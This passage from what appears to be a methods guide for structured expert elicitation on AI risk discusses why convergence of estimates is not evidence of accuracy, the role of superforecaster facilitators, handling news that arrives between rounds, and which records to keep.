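Agreement on a number isn't evidence of accuracy. Suppose five experts answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 before a meeting and 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 after it. The average is still 30. If the truth is 60, the average is as wrong as before, but the panel looks far more certain. Eight weeks of debate in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk barely moved the two sides, so a team shouldn't expect to settle a deep dispute in an afternoon, and should be suspicious if it appears to have done so.

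If the experts' ranges narrow during the discussion and nobody has brought new evidence, the narrowing needs an explanation. In the reef study, the ranges became better calibrated without becoming narrower on average. The team can include a few seed questions in the meeting and check whether discussion moves the experts' answers to them closer to the truth.

### The facilitator and the record

SaferAI asked superforecasters to lead the workshop in its ransomware study. They are used to turning vague claims into numbers and working with small probabilities. They also belong to neither panel's field, which may make it easier for them to question both panels. These advantages are plausible, but SaferAI didn't compare its workshop with one led by someone else.

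A superforecaster acting as facilitator may push a panel towards historical rates when the experts have good reason to think those rates are out of date. The facilitator should therefore keep their own estimate private until the panels have finished. A second person who knows the subject can watch for technical misunderstandings that a generalist might miss.

News can also change experts' estimates. Reports of coral bleaching appeared while the reef participants were still working, and their estimates of bleaching typically rose. An AI panel could easily learn about a new model or a major attack between its first and second estimates. The team should either set a date after which it adds no new evidence, or tell everyone about the news and ask again.

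The team needs to keep enough information for an outsider to reconstruct each change. Unlike the hazard input document, this record has to include the experts' reasons:

- every private estimate from before and after the discussion, under a code name, with the expert's reasons;
- each version of the interface sheet, and which answers came before a change in wording;
- the evidence that each panel saw, and when it saw it;
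- the numbers from the traced scenario, including any step where the panels disagreed;
- the names and roles of the participants, stored separately from the code names;
- who withdrew, and at what stage;
- the disagreements that remained, and how the team represented them in the model.
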